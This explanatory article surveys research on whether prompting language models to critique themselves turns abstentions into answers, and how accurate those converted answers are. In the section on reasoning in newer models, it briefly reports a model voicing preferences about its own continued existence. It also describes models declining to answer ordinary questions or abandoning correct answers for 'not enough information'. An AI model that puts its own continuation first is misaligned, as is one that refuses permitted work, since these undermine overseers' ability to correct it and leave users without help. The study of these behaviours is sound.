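# Does asking a language model to critique itself turn "I don't know" into an answer, and are those answers right?

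## What do abstaining, committing and self-critique mean, and how are they measured?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude use one to answer questions, but not every reply contains an answer. Suppose a user asks what year the bridge in a small town opened, and the model replies that it does not know. The user asks it to review that reply. The model writes a few sentences about its own caution and then gives a year, 1931. It received no document, search result or hint between the two replies. It may have been able to produce the right year all along, or the request for a review may have led it to guess.

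The first reply is an abstention, and the second is a commitment because it puts forward one answer. On a contested question, a commitment takes one side. Between the two replies, the model critiques itself, which means it reviews its own earlier reply with no new information from outside. The year 1931 is a converted answer, meaning an answer that a model gives, after a follow-up prompt, to a question on which it first abstained. The value of converted answers depends on why the model abstained, whether the review leads it to answer, whether the new answer is right, and whether its stated confidence is informative. Most experiments test only one of these.

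### Four reasons for not answering

A model may abstain because it cannot reliably produce an answer that exists, such as the year a bridge opened. Or the question may have no answer, because nobody knows it or because it rests on a false premise, like a question about the present king of France. A question can also be underspecified. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an owner who asks how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. Finally, a model may decline to take sides, for instance on abortion.

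Self-critique can turn an abstention into a correct answer only when the model abstained because it lacked knowledge. If a question has no answer, any answer the model commits to is wrong. The correct dose for the dog depends on its weight, which self-critique can't supply, so the best the model can do on review is ask for it. On abortion, an experimenter can record whether the model took a side and which one, but can't grade that side as correct.

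*Know Your Limits*, a survey of research on abstention (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2025), groups reasons for abstaining by whether they come from the query, the model's knowledge or human values. The last group includes requests for personal opinions and refusals on safety grounds, where the model may know the answer. Under the survey's scheme, a system should abstain completely if any one of three quantities is zero: how answerable the query is, how confident the model is in its response, and how well the query and response fit human values. Self-critique can change the model's estimate of whether a query is answerable, but not whether it actually is.

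A model's explanation of why it abstained can be wrong. In a 2026 revision of *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025), Ling, Liu and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite logic problems whose conclusions were all either true or false, but added "Unknown" as a third option. When asked why they had chosen "Unknown", the models attributed between 94.6% and 100% of these abstentions to the problem being objectively unanswerable. With the option removed, the same models got about 66% of the same problems right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. If a model knows a share *a* of the answers and guesses the rest at random, it gets *a* + (1 − *a*)/2 of them right, so 66% corresponds to knowing about 32%. By this estimate, the models could have produced the answer in roughly a third of the cases where they abstained.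 The rerun forced an answer and involved no critique, so it helps explain why models abstain but doesn't show what self-critique would do.

Experimenters therefore have to design questions that fix the reason for abstaining. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) uses two versions of each multiple-choice question, one with the right answer and one that replaces it with a wrong answer. Both include the option "I abstain from answering", which is correct only when the right answer is missing. For contested topics, Kour, Nakash and colleagues (2025), in *Think Again! The Effect of Test-Time Compute on Preferences, Opinions, and Beliefs*, kept "neutral" and "refused" as separate options on every question, because choosing the midpoint of a scale conveys something that refusing to use the scale does not.

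Recognising an abstention takes judgement. Wen and colleagues describe partial abstentions, such as "I can't answer the question, but I suppose the answer might be...". Kirichenko and colleagues count a reply as an abstention if it has caveats or answers only part of the question. They use another model, Llama 3.1 8B, to label the replies, and it was right on 88% of a hand-labelled sample. With a judge of that accuracy, some replies will appear to change from abstention to answer when only their wording has changed.

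### What counts as self-critique

*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "intrinsic self-correction" only when the same model, with the same information, produces both the first response and the correction. This excludes corrections that use outside feedback, such as the results of running the model's code, a search engine, a person, or an answer key, which the paper calls unrealistic because nobody has one in actual use. If a model first abstains on the opening date of the bridge and then answers after a search finds it, the new answer is evidence about the search rather than about self-critique. The distinction should be strict because self-correction without outside feedback often fails, as *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) reported.

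Kamoi and colleagues add the condition that the first response should be the best the model can give with the information it has. This matters here because a first prompt that pushes a model into abstaining will make almost any later review look productive.

User pressure also differs from self-critique. A user who writes "I'm sure it was 1931, please confirm" supplies a claim and pushes the model to accept it. This doesn't always make the model commit to an answer. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), an insisting user raised abstention by 41.3 percentage points in gpt-oss and by 21.1 points in Qwen3.5 when the evidence was neutral. Part of that increase may come from the request to confirm, since a model that cannot confirm a claim may reply that it is unable to answer. A confident earlier turn by the assistant instead lowered Gemma's abstention by 31.9 points. Every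 self-critique prompt contains an earlier assistant turn, so the tone of that turn may affect abstention separately from the critique.

Asking a model to rate its confidence in a reply ("How sure are you, from 0 to 100?") doesn't ask it to revise that reply, though it could still influence what the model does next. If a prompt asks for both a critique and a confidence rating, we can't tell which request caused any change in the answer.

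### Measuring confidence

Verbal confidence is a confidence level that the model writes out as a number or phrase. Token-probability confidence is calculated from the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers (a token is a word or a piece of one), so it requires access to those probabilities. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, uses two token-probability measures. For P(True), the model is shown its own answer in a new chat and must choose between two letters, one for correct and one for incorrect. For P(IK), short for "I know", the model makes a similar choice about the question before giving any answer. Both measures are the probability the model assigns to the favourable letter.

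The difference between these two matters in practice when a model abstains. If it has replied "I don't know", there is no answer for a confidence figure to describe, and "90% sure" may mean that it is 90% sure it doesn't know. An experimenter has to elicit a best guess first, or use a measure like P(IK).

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are correct. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) uses the example of a weather forecaster. A minimal requirement is that the average forecast matches the share of rainy days. A stricter one is that it rains on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast, and so on. A forecaster who announces 30% every day in a town where it rains on 30% of days meets both requirements, but the forecasts don't distinguish rainy days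 from dry ones.

The AUROC measures how well a score separates two kinds of cases, such as right and wrong answers. Here it is the probability that a random right answer scores higher than a random wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. In *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026), the average log-probability of an answer's tokens separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.86. A high AUROC does not imply calibration. A model that states 99% confidence in every right answer and 98% in every wrong one has a perfect AUROC of 1, even though all the answers it gives 98% are wrong.

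Faithfulness is another separate property of confidence. A model's stated confidence is faithful when it matches the model's internal uncertainty or later behaviour, whether or not the answer is right. Stated confidence can mislead by lacking any of these properties.

### A thousand questions

An invented example shows how the measures of answering can differ. A model answers 800 of 1,000 questions and abstains on the other 200. It then critiques its replies and changes 120 of the abstentions into answers, 70 of them right and 50 wrong, and leaves everything else unchanged.

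| | Before the critique | After the critique |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 640 | 710 |
| Wrong | 160 | 210 |
| Abstained | 200 | 80 |
| Coverage (share of questions answered) | 80% | 92% |
| Accuracy among given answers | 80% | 77.2% |
| Selective risk (share of given answers that are wrong) | 20% | 22.8% |

The model now gives 70 more right answers, but accuracy among given answers falls slightly because the converted answers are right only 58.3% of the time, compared with 80% for the original ones. A model that abstains sensibly does so on the questions it finds hardest, so even a useful critique will tend to lower this accuracy.

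Accuracy counts only right answers, so it doesn't show how many errors a model makes. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly all of them and was wrong more than three quarters of the time. It still scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which abstained often and made far fewer errors.

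The remedy is to penalize wrong answers. Let a right answer score 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −*L*. If the probability of being right is *p*, answering earns *p* − *L*(1 − *p*) on average. This is better than abstaining only when *p* is above the break-even point, *L*/(1 + *L*). Moon traces the idea to work by Chow in 1970. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the prompt, so that a model can adjust to it as a student does in an exam with negative marking.

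| Penalty *L* | Answer only above | Score before | Score after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 640 | 710 | +70 |
| 1 | 50% | 480 | 500 | +20 |
| 2 | 66.7% | 320 | 290 | −30 |
| 3 | 75% | 160 | 80 | −80 |
| 9 | 90% | −800 | −1,180 | −380 |

The critique changes the score by 70 − 50*L* points, so it raises the score only when *L* is below 1.4. Wen and colleagues list the score for *L* = 1, divided by the number of questions, as "effective reliability". Here the critique raises it from 0.48 to 0.50. At *L* = 9, the model would have scored higher by abstaining on every question, with or without the critique.

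Models do not necessarily follow this rule. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Gemma 27B was given no threshold and tended to abstain only when its confidence fell below about 38.6%. That is the break-even point for a penalty of about 0.63, which is lenient by most standards. Moon explicitly gave the threshold to 12 versions of small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Under a rule equivalent to *L* = 3, all 12 scored lower than they would have by always abstaining.

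The rule also applies to each question separately, which an average can hide. Suppose the model was right on 54 of the first 60 converted answers and 16 of the other 60. At *L* = 2, the first group adds 42 points and the second loses 72, giving the table's net loss of 30. A critique that could distinguish the two groups and convert only the first would have raised the score.

### What a fair test has to hold constant

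Models sometimes abstain on a question but commit to an answer when asked again. Ling and colleagues took each problem that models had answered with "Unknown" and gave it to the same models three more times, with no critique and with "Unknown" still an option. The models chose "Unknown" every time on 66.1% of the problems, compared with the 8.2% expected from independent draws. On the remaining third, they committed at least once. A study of self-critique therefore needs a plain repeat of the question as a baseline. If a repeat alone converted 40 of the 200 abstentions in the invented example, only about 80 of the 120 conversions after critique could be attributed to the critique.

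A review also gives the model room to reason, which it may not have had the first time. Kour and colleagues separate the effects of reviewing and reasoning with three prompts: one asks for an immediate choice, one asks for reasoning and then a choice, and one shows the model its earlier reasoning and choice and asks it to reconsider. Reconsidered choices should be compared with those made after reasoning, because a comparison with immediate choices would mix the two effects.

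Every prompt has to offer the option to abstain in the same words. Moon found that adding one line, which limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain", raised average abstention from 20% to 91% under the rule equivalent to *L* = 3. Within that format, raising the stated threshold from 50% to 90% changed abstention by less than one percentage point. When Ling and colleagues replaced "Unknown" with random words, the models still chose "Triangular" more than 30% of the time on one set of problems, and one reply that gave "Cerulean" described the word as a placeholder for uncertainty. A follow-up prompt that drops the option, or mentions it less plainly, could therefore turn many abstentions into answers even if self-critique had no effect.

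*Beyond Confidence* (2026) shows how to separate such effects when the extra request is for a confidence rating. One condition forces an answer, another adds only the option to abstain, and a third keeps that option but asks the model to rate its confidence from 1 to 10 before deciding. The same stepwise design suits critiques, particularly those with an abstention gate, a step that explicitly lets the model withhold its answer if its check fails. Because a gate repeats the offer to abstain while asking for a check, the plain repeat and the reasoning-only condition should include the same offer.

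## Does asking a model to review its answer make it give up an abstention?

In the most direct test so far, asking models to review their answers did little to end their abstentions. Some models took firmer positions on contested questions when they reasoned before answering, but reviewing their answers then made most of them slightly less firm. On questions where "not enough information" can be the right reply, a review more often leads a model to abstain than to give up an abstention.

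### Ten models and 401 opinion questions

Kour and colleagues at IBM wanted to know whether extra thinking would make models more neutral. They used Llama 3.3 70B to draft 401 multiple-choice questions on 20 topics and checked them by hand. Fourteen topics set two views against each other, such as pro-choice and pro-life, while the other six cover subjects like sports, careers and famous people. One question is whether there should be more government regulation of AI development, with five answers from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". Every question also offers "Refused" as an answer.

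Ten models answered each question five times under each of the study's three prompts: direct, reasoning and self-reflection. Under the self-reflection prompt, they reviewed their reasoned reply.

The study's non-neutrality index measures how far a model's answers are from neutral. The strongest answers on either side score 1, milder ones score 0.5, and neutral answers and refusals both score 0. The index averages these scores within each topic and then across topics.

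| Model | Direct | Reasoning | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 2.5 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| DeepSeek 3 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Granite 3 8B | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Granite 3.2 8B | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Mistral Large | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
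| Mean of the ten | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.55 |

Reasoning raised the index in six models, but the rise was large only in GPT-4o (0.19), Qwen 2.5 (0.18) and GPT-4 Turbo (0.14). The index fell in the other four models, by as much as 0.12. The range of scores also narrowed, from 0.36–0.79 under the direct prompt to 0.44–0.69 after reasoning, mainly because some of the most neutral models took firmer positions and the most opinionated ones took milder positions.

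Reflection then lowered the index in eight of the ten models, and it never changed the index by more than 0.03. Only GPT-4 Turbo became noticeably firmer. GPT-4o's index rose from 0.45 with the direct prompt to 0.62 with the reflection prompt, but the whole rise came before the review, so comparing only those two prompts would wrongly suggest that a review makes the model take sides.

### What the index can't show

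The index combines how often a model abstains with how strongly it answers. If all questions counted equally, GPT-4 Turbo's rise of 0.14 could mean that 14% of its replies changed from an abstention to the strongest answer, or that 28% changed from an abstention to a mild answer. It could also mean that 28% changed from a mild answer to the strongest one, without any abstention becoming an answer.

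In separate counts of refusals, the two GPT models refused more often than any of the others under the direct prompt, but substantially less often once they reasoned or reflected. So at least some of their shift toward firmer answers came from giving up abstentions.

GPT-4 Turbo's refusals clustered on a few topics. In the study, it gave a usable answer to only 9% of prompts on abortion and 5% on global conflicts, compared with 99% on competition versus cooperation. None of its replies were malformed, so the unusable replies must have been refusals. When it did answer on abortion, it nearly always chose the strongest pro-choice option. On a topic like this, a reply's score can change from 0 to 1 if the model answers instead of refusing.

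The index is also misleading for some changed answers. Llama 3.3 70B first answered that it was extremely concerned about AI systems using its personal data. On review, it reasoned that a machine has no personal data or feelings, and switched to "not at all concerned". That reasoning is close to an abstention, since it implies that the question doesn't apply, but the index gives both answers the same score for extremeness. Granite 3.2 8B first strongly agreed that the community's well-being matters more than the individual's. On review, it concluded that the claim "can't be universally agreed upon", which sounds like an argument for the neutral option, but it chose "disagree".

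### Did the reflection prompt favour one outcome?

The reflection prompt includes two worked examples, which could have pushed models either way. In the first, a model says taxes on high earners should rise slightly, then decides on review that they should rise significantly. This may encourage firmer answers. In the second, a model with no opinion on banning social media for minors keeps that reply, which may encourage models to leave an abstention alone.

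Less obviously, the reflection prompt also omits a sentence in the direct and reasoning prompts that tells the model to select the refusal option if it refuses to answer. "Refused" stays on the list of options. The omission should make abstaining less likely, yet the index fell in eight models. It is therefore hard to attribute the result to a prompt that discouraged abstention, though the second example may have offset some of the omission's effect.

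A bigger problem is that the review came too late to test the question cleanly. Models reviewed their reasoned replies, and by then the GPT models had already given up many of the refusals they made under the direct prompt. Nobody showed a model its bare refusal and asked it to reconsider. The study also reports overall rates without tracking individual refusals, so we can't tell how often review turned a refusal into an answer. It does count large opinion changes between reasoning and reflection, which ranged from almost none in GPT-4o to 8% in Llama 3.2 3B, but that count excludes refusals.

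The study also did not include a plain repeat of the question as a baseline. It measured how closely the five runs agreed, on a scale where 1 means identical answers. Agreement was lower after reflection than after reasoning in seven of the ten models, and in Llama 3.2 3B it dropped from 0.89 to 0.82. Some of the answers that changed on review would probably have changed again on another run.

All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, and the results may not hold for newer versions. Under the direct prompt, DeepSeek 3 and Granite 3.2 8B each kept their abstentions much more often than the version before them.

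### Refusals that end without a review

A model can also stop refusing without any review. In *MILLSTONE*, Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) asked nine models to take sides on contested American issues from Encyclopaedia Britannica's ProCon website. They gave five models all 107 issues and the other four ten of the most divisive. The prompts described both sides in neutral language but told the model to pick one, and some explicitly ruled out a neutral response.

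Claude Opus 4 still declined to take a side on 83.3% of prompts about gun control, 74.4% of those about reparations for slavery and 37.8% of those about abortion. The other models refused 0.2% of the time on average. But Opus 4 almost never refused when the prompt also included arguments written by people, even when each side had the same number of arguments.

The arguments came from outside the model, so this was not self-critique, but the result may help explain why the model abstained. Balanced arguments give little reason to prefer one side, so they probably didn't resolve any uncertainty about the issue. Triedman and Shmatikov suspect that Anthropic trained Opus 4 to refuse questions about its political views. If so, adding arguments may have made the prompt look less like a question about the model's politics and more like a request to judge a debate. A model that reasons before it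 answers writes such arguments for itself, which might explain why the GPT models in the IBM study refused less after reasoning. Neither study tested that explanation.

The IBM team found another sign that abstention depends on how directly a question asks for the model's own view. They asked the models outright which side of each topic they aligned with, and let them reply "neutral" or "prefer not to answer". The models appeared more neutral than their answers to individual questions on the same topics had suggested.

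Asking for a verdict can have a similar effect. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) gave GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. When the models received only the post, they reached no verdict 21.0% of the time. A prompt that asked for an explanation and then a verdict reduced this to 0.2%. But the rate was already down to 2.0% when the researchers put their standard instructions in the system prompt, the part of the input that sets a model's task. Most of the drop therefore seems to come from the request for a verdict, whether or not the model is asked to explain first.

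The 21.0% is approximate because another model sorted the free-form replies into categories, and two people who labelled a sample of them agreed with each other on only 66.1%. They sometimes disagreed about whether a reply meant that nobody was at fault, which is an answer, or that more information was needed, which is an abstention.

The models' verdicts were also less one-sided when they explained first. They put all the blame on one side in 67.2% of cases, compared with 71.0% when they gave the verdict first. A model that reasons before answering may thus commit to an answer that is less one-sided, much as Llama 3.3 70B became less extreme in the IBM study.

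Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also looked for reviews that models started on their own in 9,831 reasoning traces, the working that some models write before a reply, from Claude, DeepSeek R1 and QwQ-32B. In 45.8% of the traces, the model rechecked its conclusion or considered another reading. When a dilemma prompted such checks under all three versions of the instructions, the verdicts matched 37.9% of the time, compared with 76.2% for dilemmas that prompted none. The checks may not have caused this difference, because different models tended to recheck the same dilemmas, which suggests that hard cases lead to both rechecking and changed verdicts.

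### Reasoning in newer models

Tests on newer models tend to leave out either the abstention or the review. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave 100 moral scenarios to five models, with their reasoning mode off and then on. Turning it on changed the yes-or-no verdict in 1% of scenarios for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 9% for Qwen3.5-397B. Some of these changes are noise, since repeated runs in the same mode also gave different verdicts on up to 7 of the 100 scenarios. Average reasoning length ranged from 33 tokens for Claude to 2,639 for Qwen.

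So reasoning seldom moved these models from one side to the other. It might still move them out of neutrality, but the test couldn't detect that because it required a verdict every time. On the 21 scenarios where the models had disagreed, the average number of model pairs that agreed rose with reasoning from 5.4 to 6.7 out of ten, though this increase was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons Madur made.

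Two other results suggest that reasoning makes models more likely to express a position. *Pull or Not to Pull?* (2025) tested 14 models, including default and reasoning versions, on 27 moral dilemmas and found the reasoning versions more decisive. Anthropic reported on its Alignment Science Blog that Claude Sonnet 4 was more likely to express preferences about its continued existence when it reasoned for longer. Neither result involved a separate request to review an answer.

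In *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained five open models to draft a reply, critique it against a list of principles and revise it where needed. To encourage revision, they made sure that two thirds of the examples in the first stage of training included a revision. They still found no significant difference in how often the trained models refused adversarial prompts, though the refusals more often came with explanations and alternatives. Because this result concerns refusals of adversarial prompts, it is weak evidence about neutral answers or missing knowledge.

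In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), models had to choose which of two patients should receive a kidney, but could abstain by opting to flip a coin. They almost never did, so tasks like this one provide little evidence about how self-critique affects abstention.

### When "not enough information" is correct

The Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ) can show whether a review removes the right abstentions because, unlike opinion questions, it has an answer key. It tests whether models rely on stereotypes, and each scenario comes in two versions. Suppose a young man and an old man leave a shop, and the model is asked which of them forgot his wallet. The ambiguous version gives no clue, so the correct choice is "not enough information". The answerable version adds a sentence that identifies the man.

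In *Adaptive Triggering for Bias Correction in LLM Reasoning*, Kim, Mancenido and Liu (2026) interrupted GPT-4o-mini while it was reasoning and asked it to check for unsupported assumptions. The model therefore reviewed unfinished reasoning, not a completed answer. Each version had 252 questions.

| GPT-4o-mini | No check | With check | Change in right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous questions | 94.0% right | 95.2% right | about +3 |
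| Answerable questions | 92.1% right | 82.9% right | about −23 |

The three extra right answers could easily be chance, but the loss of 23 is far too large for that. If both figures are accurate, ambiguous questions would have to outnumber answerable ones by almost eight to one for this check to gain as many right answers as it loses.

The results for GPT-4o-mini don't show how many of the correct answers that the model lost became abstentions and how many became other errors. But Kim and colleagues describe a clear case of a correct answer becoming an abstention in Qwen2.5-7B. One question stated that a son had been caught drinking and driving, and the model used this evidence to answer correctly. After a prompt warned it about stereotypes, it changed its answer to "not enough information".

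That prompt belonged to a second method, which intervened whenever a model leaned towards the stereotyped answer over "not enough information". The method raised accuracy on ambiguous questions in all six open models, by 1.3 to 9.9 percentage points, but lowered accuracy on answerable questions in five of them, by 1.9 to 15.6 points. On the answerable questions, it changed 3,112 right answers to wrong ones and corrected only 761. The trigger could not distinguish reliance on a stereotype from reliance on evidence that happened to match it.

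The exception was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the only one of the six models trained specifically to reason. Its accuracy on answerable questions barely changed. It also lost no accuracy under the general check that had hurt GPT-4o-mini, even though that check interrupted it on 99% of answerable questions. This may be the more relevant result because most leading models now reason before answering, but it comes from one small model.

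*Rethinking Prompt-based Debiasing in Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar shift towards abstaining on BBQ with prompts that warn a model about possible bias. Models often answered "Unknown" even when the text contained the answer, and this counted as an improvement under the usual bias score. *Intrinsic Self-correction for Enhanced Morality* (2024) could not have detected this problem because it tested Mistral 7B only on BBQ's ambiguous questions, where a model that always replied "unknown" would get a perfect score.

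Repeating the review may add nothing. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, told a model to avoid bias and stereotypes and repeated the instruction over five rounds. The model's BBQ score peaked in the first round and then stayed the same. The first instruction came with the original question, before there was an answer to review, so the improvement came from a better initial prompt.

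Reviews can also make political answers more neutral. In *Self-Reflection Makes Large Language Models Safer, Less Biased, and Ideologically Neutral* (2024), self-reflection removed all of the partisan answers and preserved 87.7% of the non-partisan ones. The other 12.3% may not all have become partisan. The results depended on the wording of both the original question and the request to reflect.

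## What decides whether a review leads to an answer or to an abstention?

Asking a model to check itself can also make it abstain more often. The most important factor seems to be whether the prompt lets it withhold an answer. When the format requires an answer, models nearly always give one. But GPT-4.1 mini abstained on more than half of a set of factual questions when a prompt simply allowed it to. A self-critical prompt that also allowed abstention led to fewer abstentions and more errors. The tone of an earlier reply matters too. Models may answer by default because of how developers score them.

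Most of these experiments use questions that the model would otherwise answer. They test whether a check produces abstentions, not whether it ends them.

### Checking the facts before answering

Chain-of-Self-Questioning is a prompting method in which a model assesses what it knows before it answers. Şenol (2026), in *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, tested it on eleven models, including Llama 3 8B, GPT-5.5 and Claude 5 Sonnet. The model has no earlier reply to review, so this isn't self-critique in the strict sense, though it also uses no new information from outside. The main version has four steps:

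1. The model lists the information it would need to answer the question, without answering it yet.
2. For each item on the list, a separate prompt asks the model for the fact it would rely on and its confidence in that fact, from 0 to 100.
3. A program averages these confidence figures. If the average is below 90, the program records "I don't know" and the model never gets to answer.
4. Otherwise, the model receives the accepted facts and must reply with one of the answer options or the word "ABSTAIN".

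Suppose the question is when a town's bridge opened. The model might list the river, the engineer and the opening year, with confidence of 95, 95 and 50. The average is 80, so the program abstains. If the model also lists four easy facts at 100, the average rises to 91 and the model answers, even though it is no surer of the year. Şenol also tried counting only the facts the model labels as critical, which made little difference. The program then answered 88.6% of questions instead of 87.6%, and 9.2% of its replies were wrong instead of 8.9%.

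The main test used 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. In the comparison condition, the same models had to think silently and then choose an answer. The figures are averages over the eleven models.

| Share of all questions | Must answer | Self-questioning |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 86.9% | 78.7% |
| Wrong | 13.1% | 8.9% |
| Abstained | 0% | 12.3% |

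The share of given answers that were right rose from 86.9% to 89.7%, but right answers fell by about 8 points while wrong ones fell by about 4. Self-questioning therefore improves the score only when the penalty *L* for a wrong answer is above about 2. For GPT-5.5, right answers fell by 6.3 points and wrong ones by 1.8, so *L* must be above 3.5 for the score to improve.

With a stricter threshold, the models lost more right answers for each error they avoided. Raising the threshold from 50 to 80 barely changed anything, because the models' stated confidence rarely fell in that range. Raising it from 80 to 90 removed another 4.5 points of right answers and avoided only 1.6 points of errors.

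The self-questioning condition also gave models permission to abstain. Şenol did not test ordinary reasoning with that permission, so we can't tell how many of the abstentions required self-questioning. The results also don't separate abstentions that the threshold imposed from those the model chose in the last step.

The loss of right answers was much smaller on 300 open-ended questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, which Şenol gave to five of the models. Wrong answers fell from 41.2% to 27.4% of all questions, while right answers fell only from 58.8% to 55.6%. Here the final prompt did not offer the word "ABSTAIN", so the threshold probably produced nearly all the abstentions. But some of the improvement may have come from better answers, because the models could use the facts they had just listed.

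### Abstaining with and without a critique

*False Fixed Points* (Okutomi, 2025) comes closer to separating the effect of critique from the effect of permission to abstain. In a later revision, GPT-4.1 mini received 532 yes-or-no factual questions under three prompts. The first required a yes or no. The second, cautious prompt let the model abstain only if a question was too under-specified to answer responsibly. The third, self-critical prompt told it to check for uncertainty and let it abstain. The last column counts wrong answers given with at least 80% confidence.

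| Prompt | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Confidently wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must answer | 63.9% | 36.1% | 0% | 21.1% |
| Cautious | 31.8% | 10.9% | 57.3% | 2.8% |
| Self-critical | 38.5% | 18.6% | 42.9% | 6.4% |

Both prompts that allowed abstention removed most of the confident errors, but the cautious prompt, which didn't ask for a self-check, removed more. Of the answers the model gave, 74.4% were right under the cautious prompt, compared with 67.4% under the self-critical prompt. These results show that a model can become much more cautious without critiquing itself, but they don't prove that the critique made the model bolder, because the two prompts gave different grounds for abstaining.

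Okutomi also used the self-critical prompt on 70 research-level physics problems from the CritPt benchmark. The model abstained on 67% of them, compared with 43% of the factual questions. Abstaining more on harder problems is reasonable, but Okutomi didn't grade the answers in this test.

#### A critique followed by a gate

Okutomi tested a fuller version, self-critique with an abstention gate, on 100 of the questions. The model answered, critiqued its grounds for that answer, revised it or abstained, and then stated its confidence. When the model had to answer, it got 60 right and 40 wrong, and it was at least 80% confident in every wrong answer. With the critique and gate, it made no confident errors.

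However, the model now answered only 43 of the 100 questions. It got 28 right, down from 60, and 15 were still wrong, though these no longer counted as confident errors because the model gave them lower confidence. The cautious prompt did better on both counts, with 30 right answers and 10 wrong ones on the same questions. The loop's advantage was that its remaining errors came with less confidence, which could still help a user decide what to check.

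A stricter gate did worse. Okutomi had the model report reasons to withhold an answer, such as a vague comparison, a need for current or private data, or an answer that changed during the critique, and a program blocked the answer if any applied. On 335 questions held back for testing, the model answered about half and got 49.7% of those right, compared with 63.3% when it had to answer every question. Either the gate blocked right answers more often than wrong ones, or the critique had turned some right answers into wrong ones. Also requiring at least 75% confidence raised accuracy among given answers to 80%, but the model then answered only 13.4% of the questions.

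Generic critique wording had almost no effect in an earlier run on general, logic and reading questions. The model's mean confidence went from 0.875 to 0.873, and its refusal rate fell from 16.5% to 14.5%. Okutomi treats this run only as a rough check because it used different tasks, but the result suggests that telling a model to be critical may do little by itself.

### Asking again and looking for a change

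Another approach is to ask the same question twice and compare the answers. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Second Guess*, first gave models a multiple-choice question with four options, then gave it again with "I don't know" as a fifth. They kept the answer if the model chose it both times and otherwise counted the result as an abstention, even if the model had switched to another of the original four options. The idea is that a model that knows the answer should not change it when a new option appears.

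One study tested Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Granite 3.3 2B and Qwen3 4B on 100 questions from each of four benchmarks. The share of questions answered wrongly fell from 40.25% to 20.12%, and accuracy among the remaining answers rose from 59.75% to 68.40%. However, the share of questions answered correctly also fell, by 9.3 points.

The models themselves rarely abstained. Of 1,600 second replies, 32 were "I don't know" and 439 were a different answer, so the researchers' rule created most of the abstentions. Accepting the second reply instead would have reduced errors by only 2.25 points.

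A changed answer is some evidence that the first one was wrong. About 68% of the answers that changed had been wrong, compared with 40% of all first answers. But the study had no condition that repeated the question without the new "I don't know" option. Inserting that option at a random position can also change the letters of the other options, and small models may be sensitive to that. The new option may therefore have revealed little more than repeating the question would have.

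#### Letting the model verify its own answer

Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal also tested a simple form of self-critique. They showed each model its own answer, asked it to verify the answer, and counted a rejection as an abstention. This reduced errors by 7.7 points. The individual results imply that it also reduced right answers by about 5.8 points, but the paper's combined measure of errors and lost answers omits this loss.

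Whether a review leads to an abstention depends on the model as well as the prompt. Given the same request, Llama rejected its answers on about a third of the questions. Mistral did so on only 1 of 400, even though it was wrong on 44% of these questions under the original prompt.

The re-asking method helped most where models were weakest. On SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, Llama's errors fell from 68% to 32%. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, Qwen was already right on 86% of questions, and the method lost as many right answers as it avoided errors. Stronger models may therefore benefit mainly on questions that are hard for them.

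Kalai and colleagues tested a related check on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using the factual questions in SimpleQA. Each model wrote two independent answers and then judged whether they agreed. It gave the first answer if they did and abstained otherwise. All four models made fewer errors but also gave fewer right answers.

### Which checks removed the right questions?

Any method that makes a model abstain will remove some errors, even if it chooses the questions at random. A model that is right 60% of the time would lose 1.5 right answers for every wrong one it avoided by abstaining at random. A useful check should lose fewer right answers for each wrong one it avoids.

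The table compares the price of each method with that of random abstention. The second and third columns are percentage points of all questions.

| Method | Right answers lost | Wrong answers avoided | Lost per error avoided | Lost per error at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-questioning, TruthfulQA | 8.2 | 4.2 | 1.95 | 6.63 |
| Self-questioning, Natural Questions | 3.2 | 13.8 | 0.23 | 1.43 |
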